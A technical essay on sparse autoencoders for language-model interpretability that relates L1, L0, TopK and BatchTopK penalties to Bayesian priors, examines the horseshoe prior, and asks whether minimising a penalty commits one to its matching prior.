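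TopK's k also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If we multiply every activation vector by ten, k can stay the same, but the λ of an L0 penalty must rise a hundredfold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a related geometric difference between JumpReLU and TopK. A JumpReLU latent fires for every activation vector on one side of a plane, so making a vector longer can make the latent fire. TopK compares latents with one another, so it separates concepts by the angle of the activation vector.

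When atoms do not overlap, TopK finds the exact mode under its prior. Omitting a latent with input a adds a² to the squared error, so keeping the largest inputs minimises the total. More generally, Zhu and colleagues show that TopK and JumpReLU both solve a simplified L0 problem, in which the output must stay close to the encoder's raw values instead of reconstructing x. When atoms overlap, finding the exact solution would require searching over sets of latents, and the encoder only approximates it in one pass.

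Chipman and colleagues describe a family of priors that includes both TopK and independent firing. A prior in this family first assigns a probability to each possible count, then divides it equally among all sets of that size. Under independent firing the count has a binomial distribution. With 16,384 latents and π = 1/256, its mean is 64 and its standard deviation is

√(16,384 × 1/256 × 255/256) ≈ 8

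About 95% of tokens then have between 48 and 80 active latents, and only about 5% have exactly 64. Under TopK, every token has exactly 64. If a token contains 30 features, the other 34 latents must still fire, and if it contains 90, at least 26 features go unrepresented.

TopK's fixed total is a strong assumption about how many latents fire on each token, but it barely changes the relationship between any two latents compared with independent firing. Once a latent for Paris is active, the probability that a latent for France is also active is still 0.391% under independent firing, and 0.385% under TopK, where the Paris latent fills one of the 64 places.

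Treating all sets of the same size alike causes another problem when a dictionary contains near-copies of an atom. With ten copies of an atom for French text, the prior probability that at least one of them fires is almost ten times as high, even though the text is no more likely to be French. Chipman and colleagues illustrate this with two unrelated predictors. When they add a near-copy of the second, a uniform prior over sets cuts the probability of the model containing only the first from 0.3 to 0.15. They suggest "dilution" priors, which divide the original probability among the copies. L0, TopK and BatchTopK don't divide it, so the prior probability they imply for a concept depends on how many atoms represent it.

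### BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues proposed BatchTopK because they doubted that every token needs the same number of latents. During training, the encoder keeps the kB largest values across all tokens and latents in a batch of B tokens. Their batches had 4,096 tokens, so with k = 64 the encoder keeps 262,144 values, and the number per token can vary.

After training, a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest value kept in each of several batches and use the average of these values as a fixed threshold. This turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the same conversion. *Sparse but Wrong* also describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

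The conversion works because keeping the largest values in a batch is the same as keeping every value above a shared threshold. BatchTopK therefore behaves like an L0 penalty whose coefficient adjusts until the average number of active features per input is k, which the researcher chooses. With JumpReLU, the researcher instead chooses the coefficient, and the average number depends on it.

For BatchTopK, as for TopK, Lubana and colleagues assume that all sets of active latents of the same size are equally likely and that the prior over their strengths is flat. But they let the number of active latents vary from token to token around a mean of k. One formula in their derivation penalises each token's count for differing from k, although the algorithm constrains only the batch total, which doesn't determine how the counts are distributed. If all ways of placing the 262,144 active values in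 the batch are equally likely, the count per token has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of about 8, almost exactly as if latents fired independently.

The number of features that fired did vary in the trained SAEs. In the example that Bussmann and colleagues plot, it ranged from 1 to more than 80. If features fired independently, the standard deviation would be about 4, 6 and 8 for the values of k they tried (16, 32 and 64), so a range this wide is unlikely under a single firing rate. However, the peak at the low end came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information, and the spread would be less striking without that marker.

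TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in whether every input must activate the same number of features, so comparing them tests that assumption fairly directly. At the same average number of active features, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. This is evidence against a fixed count, but it does not test the flat strengths or equal firing rates that both priors assume.

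The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error on both models, but when Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at 32 and 64 active latents. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK in reconstruction. Letting the count vary seems to help, but these results do not establish which distribution of counts is right.

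The table sets these priors beside that of L1, for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and a target of 64 active per token.

| Penalty or rule | Matching prior | Rarity | Strength when active | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Independent exponential distributions | No exact zeros; β sets how often values are small | Small values most likely, governed by the same β | All 16,384, though many may be close to zero |
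| L0, as in JumpReLU | Independent spike-and-slab distributions with a very wide slab | The same π for every latent | Almost flat | 64 ± 8 for π = 1/256 |
| TopK | All sets of k latents equally likely | k/16,384 for every latent | Flat up to an arbitrary limit | Exactly 64 |
| BatchTopK | All sets of the same size equally likely, with a mean size of k | k/16,384 for every latent, on average | Flat up to an arbitrary limit | 64 on average; ± 8 if latents fire independently |

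## What does the horseshoe prior assume, and could an SAE use it?

A spike-and-slab prior gives every latent an on/off switch, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible settings on each token. That is too many to average over, and taking the mode instead keeps some latents that are probably off. Statisticians have therefore looked for continuous priors that separate signal from noise almost as sharply as a switch. Carvalho, Polson and Scott proposed the best known of these, the horseshoe prior, in *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe* (2009) and developed its theory in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (2010).

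For a latent z, the horseshoe prior is

z ~ N(0, τ²ℓ²), with p(ℓ) = 2/(π(1 + ℓ²)) for ℓ ≥ 0

The horseshoe prior gives each latent a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is the product of a global scale τ, shared by all latents, and a local scale ℓ of its own. The local scales follow a half-Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that about one in 157 is above 100, even though half are below 1. A small τ pulls every latent towards zero, and a large ℓ allows an occasional latent to be large anyway. Statisticians call priors of this form global-local priors. They usually write λ for the local scale, but here λ is already the weight of the penalty. From now on, τ is the global scale, and the width of the slab, previously τ, is c. As with the Laplace prior, an SAE would use only the positive half.

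### Keep it or kill it

A single atom again shows what the prior does. Let the input a be the latent's true value plus Gaussian noise, and set σ = 1 and τ = 1. If we knew ℓ, the prior would be an ordinary Gaussian with variance ℓ², and the posterior mean would be

E(z | a, ℓ) = aℓ²/(1 + ℓ²) = (1 − κ)a, where κ = 1/(1 + ℓ²)

The shrinkage weight κ is the share of the input that the prior removes. At κ = 0 the estimate equals the input, and at κ = 1 it is zero.

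The distribution of ℓ determines that of κ. Since 1 + ℓ² = 1/κ, the half-Cauchy density is 2κ/π. Changing variables from ℓ to κ multiplies it by |dℓ/dκ| = 1/(2κ^(3/2)(1 − κ)^(1/2)), which gives

p(κ) = 1/(π√(κ(1 − κ)))

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is infinite at 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle, and this U shape gives the horseshoe its name. A third of the probability lies below 1/4 and a third above 3/4, so the prior favours keeping nearly all of the input or removing nearly all of it.

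Many other priors are Gaussians with a random variance, so the same weight can describe them. Examples include the Laplace prior, as Park and Casella construct it, and the Student-t prior, in which the inverse of the variance has a gamma distribution. The table uses σ = 1 and standard scales. The Cauchy is the Student-t with one degree of freedom, and the spike-and-slab has π = 1/2 and a slab of width 10.

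| Prior | Input almost kept (κ < 0.1) | In between | Input almost removed (κ > 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| Cauchy | 26% | 74% | 0.3% |
| Horseshoe, τ = 1 | 20% | 59% | 20% |
| Spike-and-slab | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The Laplace prior mostly favors partial shrinkage. Its density peaks at κ = 1/4 and vanishes at κ = 0, which is why it shrinks even very strong inputs. A narrower Laplace prior removes more noise but also shrinks every strong input more. The Cauchy prior preserves strong inputs but rarely removes weak ones. (Carvalho and colleagues describe its density as approaching a constant at κ = 1, but the formula in their table goes to zero there, which agrees with *Generalized Double Pareto Shrinkage* by Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011).) A spike-and-slab prior allows only two values, κ = 1 for the spike and κ = 1/(1 + c²) for the slab. Among these priors, the horseshoe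 comes closest to that behavior without using a discrete on/off variable.

### How τ sets the expected sparsity

With τ = 1 the horseshoe expects to keep as many latents as it removes, which is far from sparse. For other values of τ and σ, the weight becomes κ = 1/(1 + τ²ℓ²/σ²), and a smaller τ moves it towards 1. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, turn this into a way of choosing τ. They add up 1 − κ over all D coefficients of a regression and call the sum the effective number of non-zero coefficients. Setting its prior mean equal to a guess p₀ gives

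τ₀ = (p₀/(D − p₀)) × σ/√n

Here n is the number of observations. It appears because a standardised predictor is a column of n numbers with squared length n. An SAE's atom has length 1, so the matching value is n = 1. For 64 active latents out of 16,384,

τ₀ = (64/16,320)σ = σ/255 ≈ 0.0039σ

τ₀/σ equals π/(1 − π), the odds that a latent is on under a spike-and-slab prior with π = 1/256. Piironen and Vehtari criticise default choices that centre τ near 1 or σ. With τ = σ, the effective number of active latents would be 8,192.

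The horseshoe matches the spike-and-slab in the average effective count of active latents, but not in how strong those latents are. When t is well above τ, a horseshoe latent exceeds t with probability of about 0.51τ/t. With σ = 1 and τ = 1/255, this gives an average of about 33 latents per token above 1, three above 10 and a third of a latent above 100. An effective count of 64 therefore comes mainly from many weak latents that the estimate only partly keeps.

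As in the exponential prior, one parameter controls both how rarely and how strongly a latent fires, but the horseshoe's heavy tail weakens the link between the two. A horseshoe latent that exceeds 10 on 1% of tokens exceeds 1 on about 10% of them, compared with 63% under the exponential prior. This is much closer to a rare but strong feature, but not a full match. Such a feature would have almost no values between 1 and 10, while most of the horseshoe latent's values above 1 still fall in that range.

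### Weak, borderline and strong inputs

The local scale is unknown in practice, so the horseshoe estimate averages κ over its posterior distribution. Van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014), in *The Horseshoe Estimator*, write the result as a ratio of two integrals. With σ = 1 and w = 1 − κ,

E(z | a) = a × ∫ w^(1/2) g(w) dw / ∫ w^(−1/2) g(w) dw

where g(w) = exp(a²w/2)/(τ² + (1 − τ²)w) and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The exponential shifts the weight towards w = 1 as the input grows, so strong inputs lose little. The table compares the result with the thresholding rules of the L1 and L0 penalties, using the L0 threshold of 3.3 that follows from π = 1/256.

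| Rule | Input 1.5 | Input 4 | Input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold at 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Soft threshold at 3.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Hard threshold at 3.3 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Horseshoe mean, τ = 1 | 0.66 | 3.45 | 9.80 |
| Horseshoe mean, τ = 1/255 | 0.006 | 1.25 | 9.79 |

Lowering τ from 1 to 1/255 removes almost all of the weak input and barely changes the strong one. Soft thresholding cannot do this, because raising its threshold from 1 to 3.3 subtracts another 2.3 from the strong input. The horseshoe and hard thresholding differ most at an input of 4, where hard thresholding keeps the whole input and the horseshoe keeps less than a third. Under a spike-and-slab prior with a slab of width 10, a latent with that input has only about an even chance of being on, and the horseshoe estimate reflects this uncertainty.

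The horseshoe mean is never exactly zero for a non-zero input, so all 16,384 latents would stay active and L0 would not be a useful measure. Bhadra and colleagues describe the usual remedy of treating a coefficient as a signal when the average of 1 − κ exceeds one half. With τ = 1/255, the average crosses one half at an input of about 4.2.

### What is proved

The theory of the horseshoe mostly concerns a problem in which each of n unknown values has its own noisy measurement and only p of the values are non-zero. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected squared error that any estimator can guarantee. When n and p both grow and p/n goes to zero, this risk is about 2σ²p log(n/p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For n = 16,384, p = 64 and σ = 1, it is about 710, compared with 16,384 for using the raw measurements as estimates.

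Van der Pas and colleagues proved that the horseshoe mean with τ = p/n has at most about twice the minimax risk in this limit. They also proved that the posterior concentrates around the true values at the same rate, which is necessary for its spread to be a sensible measure of uncertainty. These results assume that p is known, but they also give conditions under which estimating τ from the data preserves the risk bound. According to Bhadra and colleagues, later work established the guarantees for τ estimated by maximum likelihood or given its own prior. Proofs also assumed that the noise variance was known until Bandyopadhyay and Ghosh gave it a prior in *Asymptotic Minimax Estimation under Global–Local Priors* (2026).

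Van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber (2015), in *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem*, found that the horseshoe's guarantees extend to a broad class of priors. The tails must be at least as heavy as the Laplace prior's, and enough probability must lie near zero. The Laplace prior puts too little probability near zero unless β is so large that it ruins the estimates of the non-zero values. The Lasso, which is the posterior mode under the Laplace prior, still achieves the optimal rate, because the mode doesn't depend on how much probability surrounds it. Other methods can also be more accurate than the horseshoe, even though it is near the minimax rate. In one simulation that the 2014 paper reports, with 1,000 values of which 100 were non-zero, an empirical Bayes method had much lower error than the horseshoe in every case.

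The simple problem corresponds to an SAE whose atoms are at right angles. In superposition, there are more latents than entries in the activation vector, so the latents can't each have their own measurement. Piironen and Vehtari say it is unclear whether the optimal choice of τ carries over to general predictors. It is even less clear whether it carries over to a dictionary that changes during training.

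### Limiting the tails

The horseshoe shrinks large values only slightly, which is a weakness when the data provide little information about a coefficient. Piironen and Vehtari give the example of logistic regression in which the predictors separate the two classes perfectly. The likelihood then stays almost flat as the coefficients grow, and the horseshoe's tails do little to limit their size.

They therefore multiply the Gaussian for each coefficient by a second Gaussian of width c, which replaces the local scale ℓ with a smaller one:

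ℓ̃² = c²ℓ²/(c² + τ²ℓ²)

The new scale ℓ̃ is almost ℓ when τℓ is much smaller than c, and the standard deviation τℓ̃ levels off at c when τℓ is much larger. This prior, called the regularised horseshoe, is the continuous counterpart of a spike-and-slab prior with a slab of finite width. With σ = 1 and c = 10, κ cannot fall below 1/101, so the estimate for an input of 10 is at most 9.9. Piironen and Vehtari recommend giving c a prior as well, unless the scale of the large coefficients is well known.

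An SAE has a similar problem with flat directions. In the example of three atoms 120 degrees apart, only the prior can favour the weights (1, 0, 0) over (7, 6, 6). The horseshoe favours (1, 0, 0), but less strongly as the weights grow, because doubling a large value only divides the density by about four. Under an exponential prior with β = 1, doubling a value from 10 to 20 divides the density by about 22,000.

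### The infinite peak

To use the horseshoe as a training penalty, the obvious step is to set R(z) = −log p(z). The density has no closed form, but Carvalho and colleagues give tight bounds. For τ = 1 and K = 1/√(2π³),

(K/2) log(1 + 4/z²) < p(z) < K log(1 + 2/z²)

Both bounds go to infinity at z = 0, so the penalty goes to minus infinity. A single latent at exactly zero makes the joint density infinite, whatever values the other latents take and however badly the code reconstructs the activation vector. The MAP estimate is therefore meaningless, since even the all-zero code is an optimum for every token. An SAE would have this problem immediately, because ReLU sets most latents to exactly zero.

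The posterior mean avoids this because it depends on probability, and the peak is too narrow to contain much. At z = 10⁻⁶ the density is only about 30 times as high as at z = 1. The horseshoe therefore works well when the estimate is the posterior mean and fails when it is the posterior mode, the reverse of the Laplace prior. Bhadra and colleagues describe a "horseshoe-like" prior with the closed-form density log(1 + τ²/z²)/(2πτ). The closed form makes computation easier, but the prior has the same infinite peak.

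### The logarithmic penalty

Armagan and colleagues' generalised double Pareto prior replaces the infinite peak with a finite corner, like the Laplace prior's, and keeps the heavy tails. It is a Laplace prior whose rate β is itself random, with a gamma distribution of shape α and rate η. Scaled to the noise, it gives the loss

‖x − Dz‖² + 2σ²(α + 1) Σ log(ση + z)

For a single atom, an active latent shrinks by σ²(α + 1)/(ση + z). This shrinkage decreases as the latent grows, whereas under L1 it is constant. The log(1 + a²) penalty that Olshausen and Field tried on images has zero slope at zero, so it does not produce exact zeros.

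The rule is continuous when η = √(α + 1), and it then sets inputs below σ√(α + 1) to zero. With σ = 1 and α = 1, inputs of 1.5 and 10 become 0.39 and 9.82, close to the horseshoe means for τ = 1. Raising the threshold to 3.3 requires α to be about 10, which lowers the estimates for inputs of 4 and 10 to 1.9 and 9.1. Armagan and colleagues note this trade-off between removing noise and preserving signals. Soft thresholding with the same threshold shrinks both inputs much more. A smaller η improves the estimates of strong inputs but introduces a jump at the threshold.

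In their simulations, the logarithmic penalty did better than the Lasso only when the nonzero coefficients were few and large. With 400 observations, five coefficients of 3 and the rest zero, the median error was 0.111 for the MAP estimate with α = η = 1, compared with 0.205 for the horseshoe mean and 0.276 for the Lasso. When every coefficient was 0.85, the same MAP estimate had an error of 0.739, compared with 0.485 for the Lasso.

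### Heavy-tailed penalties in SAEs

Researchers have tried several penalties of this kind in SAEs, mainly to reduce shrinkage. In *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues replaced each latent's absolute value in the penalty with its hyperbolic tangent, which rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at 1. For large values it acts like an L0 penalty, and like L0 it corresponds to a proper prior only with a slab. It gave lower reconstruction error for the same number of active latents, but a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the features were significantly less interpretable. Removing shrinkage alone does not explain this, since Gated SAEs also remove shrinkage without a clear loss of interpretability.

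A square-root penalty, β√z, corresponds to a proper prior whose tails are heavier than the exponential's but lighter than the horseshoe's. *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* tested this penalty on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The penalty lowered reconstruction error with fewer active latents, and the lengths of the reconstructions improved markedly, as one would expect if it shrinks strong latents less. But at around 15 active latents per token, it became worse than L1. In the same post, a fourth root, which gives an even heavier tail, did worse than the square root.

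The logarithmic penalty appears to have had only informal trials in SAEs. The evidence so far is that one penalty improved the metrics but harmed interpretability, and another helped over part of the range on one layer of a small model. Both results depend on the optimisation as well as the prior. For example, the slope of √z is infinite at zero, which makes it hard for training to revive a latent that has become weak.

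### Which scale belongs to what?

In a regression with a horseshoe prior, each predictor has one coefficient and therefore one local scale. An SAE has an activation for every latent on every token, so anyone adapting the horseshoe must decide how the activations share local scales.

Suppose first that each latent has a single ℓ for all tokens. Given ℓ, the latent's values across tokens are Gaussian, and the horseshoe shape applies only to differences between latents. This prior encodes the belief that some latents are useful and many are not, but not that a useful latent is zero on most tokens. For example, a feature with strength 10 on one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere has an average squared strength of 1. If it is measured with noise of variance 1, then with enough tokens the estimate of τ²ℓ² is also 1 and κ is 1/2. This shrinks an input of 10 to 5 and removes only half the noise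 on the other 99 tokens. The adaptive L1 weights of Chaudhry and colleagues have the same flaw.

Alternatively, each latent could have a separate ℓ on each token. Each activation then has its own horseshoe distribution, so under the prior most activations are near zero and a few are strong. The estimate for the same feature would keep nearly all of an input of 10. But with a single τ shared across all latents and tokens, the prior again gives all latents the same firing rate. Giving each latent its own τ would allow the rates to differ, and giving each token its own τ would allow some tokens to activate more latents than others.

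Researchers have placed such scales in different parts of variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution over latent values. *A Sparsity-promoting Dictionary Model for Variational Autoencoders* (2022) combines a dictionary with a Gaussian prior whose variance parameter is specific to each input's code. *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis* (2018) instead puts a group-sparse prior on the weights, so the connections between latents and outputs are sparse.

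No published SAE for language models appears to use a true horseshoe prior on its latents. The closest work is *Sparse encoding for more-interpretable feature-selecting representations in probabilistic matrix factorization* (2020), which trains a probabilistic autoencoder with methods developed for horseshoe priors in Bayesian neural networks. It approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution and rewrites the half-Cauchy in terms of inverse-gamma variables for numerical stability. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes an SAE probabilistic by combining TopK with a variational autoencoder, but it does not use a horseshoe prior.

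A horseshoe SAE is possible in principle. Its encoder could output a distribution for each latent, or it could replace ReLU with the posterior-mean formula and use a cut-off to decide which latents are active. Either design would have to estimate an average instead of minimising a penalty. The posterior-mean formula would be exact only for atoms that do not overlap.

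## Does minimising a penalty commit anyone to the matching prior?

A researcher who believes that latents follow an exponential distribution, assumes Gaussian noise and wants the most probable latent values will minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty. But someone can minimise the same loss without holding any of these views. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, call inferring the belief from the loss a "reverse reading" and a widespread misconception. They say people choose L1 because it produces zeros, which is useful when they expect a few large values to describe the data well.

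### One estimator can fit several priors

A Bayesian estimate depends on a prior and on a loss function, which specifies how bad each error is. The posterior mean is the best estimate when the loss is squared error, while the MAP estimate corresponds to a loss that treats all inexact estimates as equally bad. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed that under Gaussian noise the posterior mean for any prior also minimises squared error plus some penalty. In general, that penalty is not the negative log of the prior.

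A single atom shows where the second penalty comes from. Let p(z) be the prior and q(a) the density of the inputs, which is the prior blurred by the noise. Tweedie's formula, which Polson and Sun use to construct such penalties, gives the posterior mean as

E(z | a) = a + σ² (log q)′(a)

where the prime denotes a derivative. An output z minimises (a − z)² + S(z) only if S′(z) = 2(a − z). If z is the posterior mean, this becomes

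S′(z) = −2σ² (log q)′(a)

For the MAP estimate, the penalty's slope is −2σ² (log p)′(z), so the penalty comes from the density of the latent values. The posterior mean's penalty comes instead from the density of the noisy inputs, which is smoother.

Take a spike-and-slab prior with σ = 1, π = 1/256 and a slab of width 10.

| Input a | Posterior mean z | Slope of its penalty at z |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.002 | 3.0 |
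| 3 | 0.10 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 0.2 |

The joint mode under the spike-and-slab prior gives an L0 penalty, which jumps at zero, plus a small ridge term. The posterior mean gives a smooth penalty that rises steeply for small outputs and is almost flat for large ones. Someone who read this smooth penalty as a negative log prior would infer a continuous density with no spike. The same estimator is therefore both the posterior mean under the spike-and-slab prior, which minimises expected squared error, and the MAP estimate under the continuous density.

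Gribonval and Machart, in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* (2013), extended the result to values observed through a matrix, as an SAE's latents are observed through its decoder. They concluded that a penalty alone does not determine a prior, because the prior also depends on the loss function.

However, this argument does not give L1 a second exact prior. The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to the input is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, which is positive unless the prior is a point mass. The posterior mean therefore rises whenever the input does. Soft thresholding returns zero for every input of magnitude below λ/2, so it is not the posterior mean under any prior, except in the trivial case where every output is zero. The same is true of hard thresholding. L1 can still approximate a posterior mean, and Gribonval and Nikolova say it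 does so well for a heavy-tailed prior.

### Changing the noise level

A penalty that reproduces the posterior mean at one noise level may fail at another. For the MAP estimate, the penalty is −log p(z) at every noise level, and σ changes only the weight of the squared error. Liu (2026) proved, in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, that no single penalty can reproduce the posterior mean at any two different noise levels when only this weight changes, if the prior is confined to a bounded region and is not a point mass.

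The proof compares the penalties that work at the two noise levels. Each is unique up to an added constant, so one penalty could work at both levels only if the two differed by a constant. Liu shows that their difference is positive throughout the interior of the range of possible outputs but falls to zero towards its outermost point, so it is not constant. An output close to that point requires a posterior concentrated there at either noise level, so the penalties can differ only slightly. A Gaussian prior, which is unbounded, is an exception because one quadratic penalty works at every noise level.

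A penalty derived for one noise level can work almost as well at another. For a value that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, Liu applied the penalty for a noise variance of 2 at a variance of 3. The mean squared error rose by 0.0026, which is small relative to the prior variance of 1. A compromise penalty reduced the excess error to about 0.0006 at both noise levels.

SAEs are commonly trained with the same R and several values of λ. Under the MAP reading, these runs can share one prior and differ only in noise level, since λ = 2σ²β. Under the posterior-mean reading, they generally cannot if the latents are bounded. Liu's theorem therefore makes the MAP reading simpler, but it does not show that anyone holds the corresponding belief. The theorem also concerns values measured separately, whereas an SAE's atoms overlap.

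### Is the mode a reasonable thing to want?

There are good reasons to prefer the mode to the posterior mean. Suppose two atoms are nearly identical and an activation vector fits either equally well. The posterior mean divides the strength between them, while the mode under a sparse prior can assign it all to one, which is easier to interpret. Gribonval and Nikolova describe a similar problem in recovering angles known only up to full turns, where averaging several equally good answers produces a useless one.

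The MAP estimate can also be a proper Bayesian estimate under a different cost. Gribonval and Nikolova report a theorem of Burger and colleagues that, for smooth convex penalties, the MAP estimate minimises an expected cost with two parts, the squared error in the reconstruction and a measure of distance built from the penalty. Gribonval and Nikolova object that this makes the cost of an error depend on beliefs about the data, when it would be more natural to choose the task first.

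The mode also depends on how we measure the latent. The exponential prior peaks at z = 0. If we express the same belief as a density over log z, the peak is at z = 1/β, and the MAP estimate is never zero. The exact zeros of L1 therefore come from both the exponential prior and the decision to take the mode on the original scale.

### Data from the L1 prior are not sparse

A literal belief in the exponential prior would also conflict with the usual reason for choosing L1. In *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) asked how well a few large values can represent a long vector of independent Laplace draws. They measured the error by the energy (sum of squares) of the values left out.

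With β = 1, a latent exceeds t with probability exp(−t), so the largest fraction f of the latents lies above t = log(1/f). Integrating z² exp(−z) from this threshold upwards and dividing by the total, which is 2, gives their share of the energy. The share left in all the other latents is

G(f) = 1 − f(1 + log(1/f) + ½ log²(1/f))

For f = 1/256, the logarithm is 5.545, the bracket is 21.92 and G is 0.914. The 64 largest of 16,384 latents therefore contain less than 9% of the energy. It takes about 1,130 latents to capture half the energy and about 5,440 to capture 90%.

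The formula does not contain β because changing β rescales all the latents equally, so a larger β makes the vectors smaller but no sparser. Under a spike-and-slab prior with π = 1/256, the 64 largest latents contain nearly all the energy. The horseshoe prior has infinite variance, and under such priors, if we keep the largest latents up to any fixed fraction of the total, the share of the energy left out tends to zero as the number of latents grows.

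The difference determines whether L1 can recover the original values. Gribonval and colleagues studied compressed sensing, the recovery of a long vector from a smaller number of measurements, each a random weighted sum of the vector's entries. They quote a rule for how many noiseless measurements L1 needs for exact recovery. If 64 of 16,384 entries are non-zero, the rule gives about 1,930 measurements, or 12% of the vector's length, whatever the non-zero values are.

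With Laplace data, the same number of measurements is far too few. Ordinary least squares, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, leaves an expected relative squared error of 88%. Yet when the number of measurements is below about 15% of the vector's length, least squares beats even a sparse method that knows in advance which entries are largest. L1 therefore works badly on vectors drawn from its matching prior, though it works well on sparse vectors that don't fit that prior. These results assume random measurements and a two-sided Laplace distribution, whereas an SAE has learned directions and non-negative latents. They still rule out the argument that L1 works because the latents follow the exponential prior.

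### The geometric explanation

L1 gives sparse solutions because of the shape of its level sets, the sets of points with equal penalty. In two dimensions, the points with |z₁| + |z₂| = 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes. Suppose the data require z₁ + 2z₂ = 2. If we enlarge the diamond from zero, it first touches this line at (0, 1), where one value is zero. A circle, the level set of the squared penalty, first touches the line at (0.4, 0.8), where neither value is zero. In higher dimensions, the L1 shape has corners and edges on which many values are zero, so a solution with few non-zero values is typical.

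This explanation involves no distribution of strengths, but it does require the true values to be sparse or nearly so. Gribonval and colleagues attribute such sparsity to a density's heavy tails rather than its shape near zero. Their example is wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its detail at different scales. A relatively light-tailed density fitted to small image patches matched the small coefficients well at every resolution, but its overall fit worsened quickly as the patches grew. A heavy-tailed density fitted better across resolutions, and the two densities led to opposite conclusions about whether large images are compressible. A good fit to the many small values is therefore weak evidence about sparsity.

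### A good mode with a poor posterior

Someone who accepts the exponential prior as a rough model might care only about good estimates, but a Bayesian model also gives a full posterior, which should show how uncertain those estimates are. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, proved that the full posterior behind the Lasso misrepresents this uncertainty even when the Lasso's estimates are good.

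Their proof uses the simplest case, in which each of N unknown values has its own measurement with noise of variance 1. The usual choice of β is about √(2 log N), or 4.4 for N = 16,384. If all the true values are zero, soft thresholding at 4.4 removes almost all the noise, leaving an expected total squared error of about 0.015. A random draw from the posterior has a total squared error of about 1,650, because each value remains uncertain by about 0.3 and these errors add up over 16,384 values. In general, the distance between the posterior's draws and the truth grows almost as fast as √N, much faster than the error of a good sparse estimator.

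This happens because no single value of β suits both absent and present latents. Castillo and colleagues attribute the mode's success to its sparsity-inducing geometry, "not to the Bayesian connection".

A spike-and-slab prior avoids the conflict because the spike handles the absent values. Castillo and colleagues show that its full posterior can contract towards the truth at nearly the best rate if the prior penalises large numbers of non-zero values strongly enough. When predictors overlap, the result also requires conditions that prevent small groups of predictors from nearly cancelling one another. A Laplace distribution works well as the slab, so the L1 prior fails because it uses one distribution for both absent and present values.

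In *Needles and Straw in a Haystack*, Castillo and van der Vaart (2012) studied the case where each value is measured separately. They found that slabs with tails at least as heavy as the Laplace distribution's give good results, while a Gaussian slab shrinks large values too much. Reading the prior literally as a belief is therefore more defensible for a spike-and-slab prior than for an exponential one. However, an L0 penalty still gives its user only the joint mode, and these guarantees apply to the full posterior.

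### How SAE training departs from Bayesian inference

These results all concern a known dictionary, but an SAE learns its dictionary together with the latents, which changes the role of the prior. A Bayesian method usually compares dictionaries by how probable they make the activation vectors, averaged over all possible latent values. SAE training instead compares them by their loss at a single set of latent values for each token.

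Choosing the dictionary that makes the data most probable under a prior can give a very different answer from minimising the matching penalty. Suppose activations are single numbers x = dz with no noise, and z has an exponential prior with mean 1. Then x is exponential with mean d, and the data are most probable when d equals the average of x. If we instead minimise the L1 penalty over d and z together, d grows without limit. The rules on atom length prevent this, so an SAE's scale comes from those rules rather than from the prior. Joint minimisation also determines the atoms' directions, and it favours those that allow a low penalty as well as accurate reconstruction.

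The second departure is that the encoder makes a single pass instead of running a search on each token. Mencattini and colleagues call this amortised sparse inference, because the encoder is learned once and reused across many tokens. Its output can differ from the MAP estimate, even when the dictionary and the prior are correct.

If two atoms are 60 degrees apart and the encoder measures the activation vector along each, the second latent receives an input of 0.5 both when only its own feature is present, at strength 0.5, and when only the first feature is present, at strength 1. A search over latent values would distinguish these cases, because in the second case the first atom accounts for the whole vector. The encoder can cancel some overlaps by using directions that differ from the atoms. Cancelling all of them would require WD to be the identity matrix, which is impossible when there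 are more latents than entries in the activation vector.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple non-linear function must fall short of the best code in settings where compressed sensing would recover it. Two SAEs with the same penalty but different encoders can therefore return different latents for the same activation vector. An encoder's form also adds assumptions about feature geometry.

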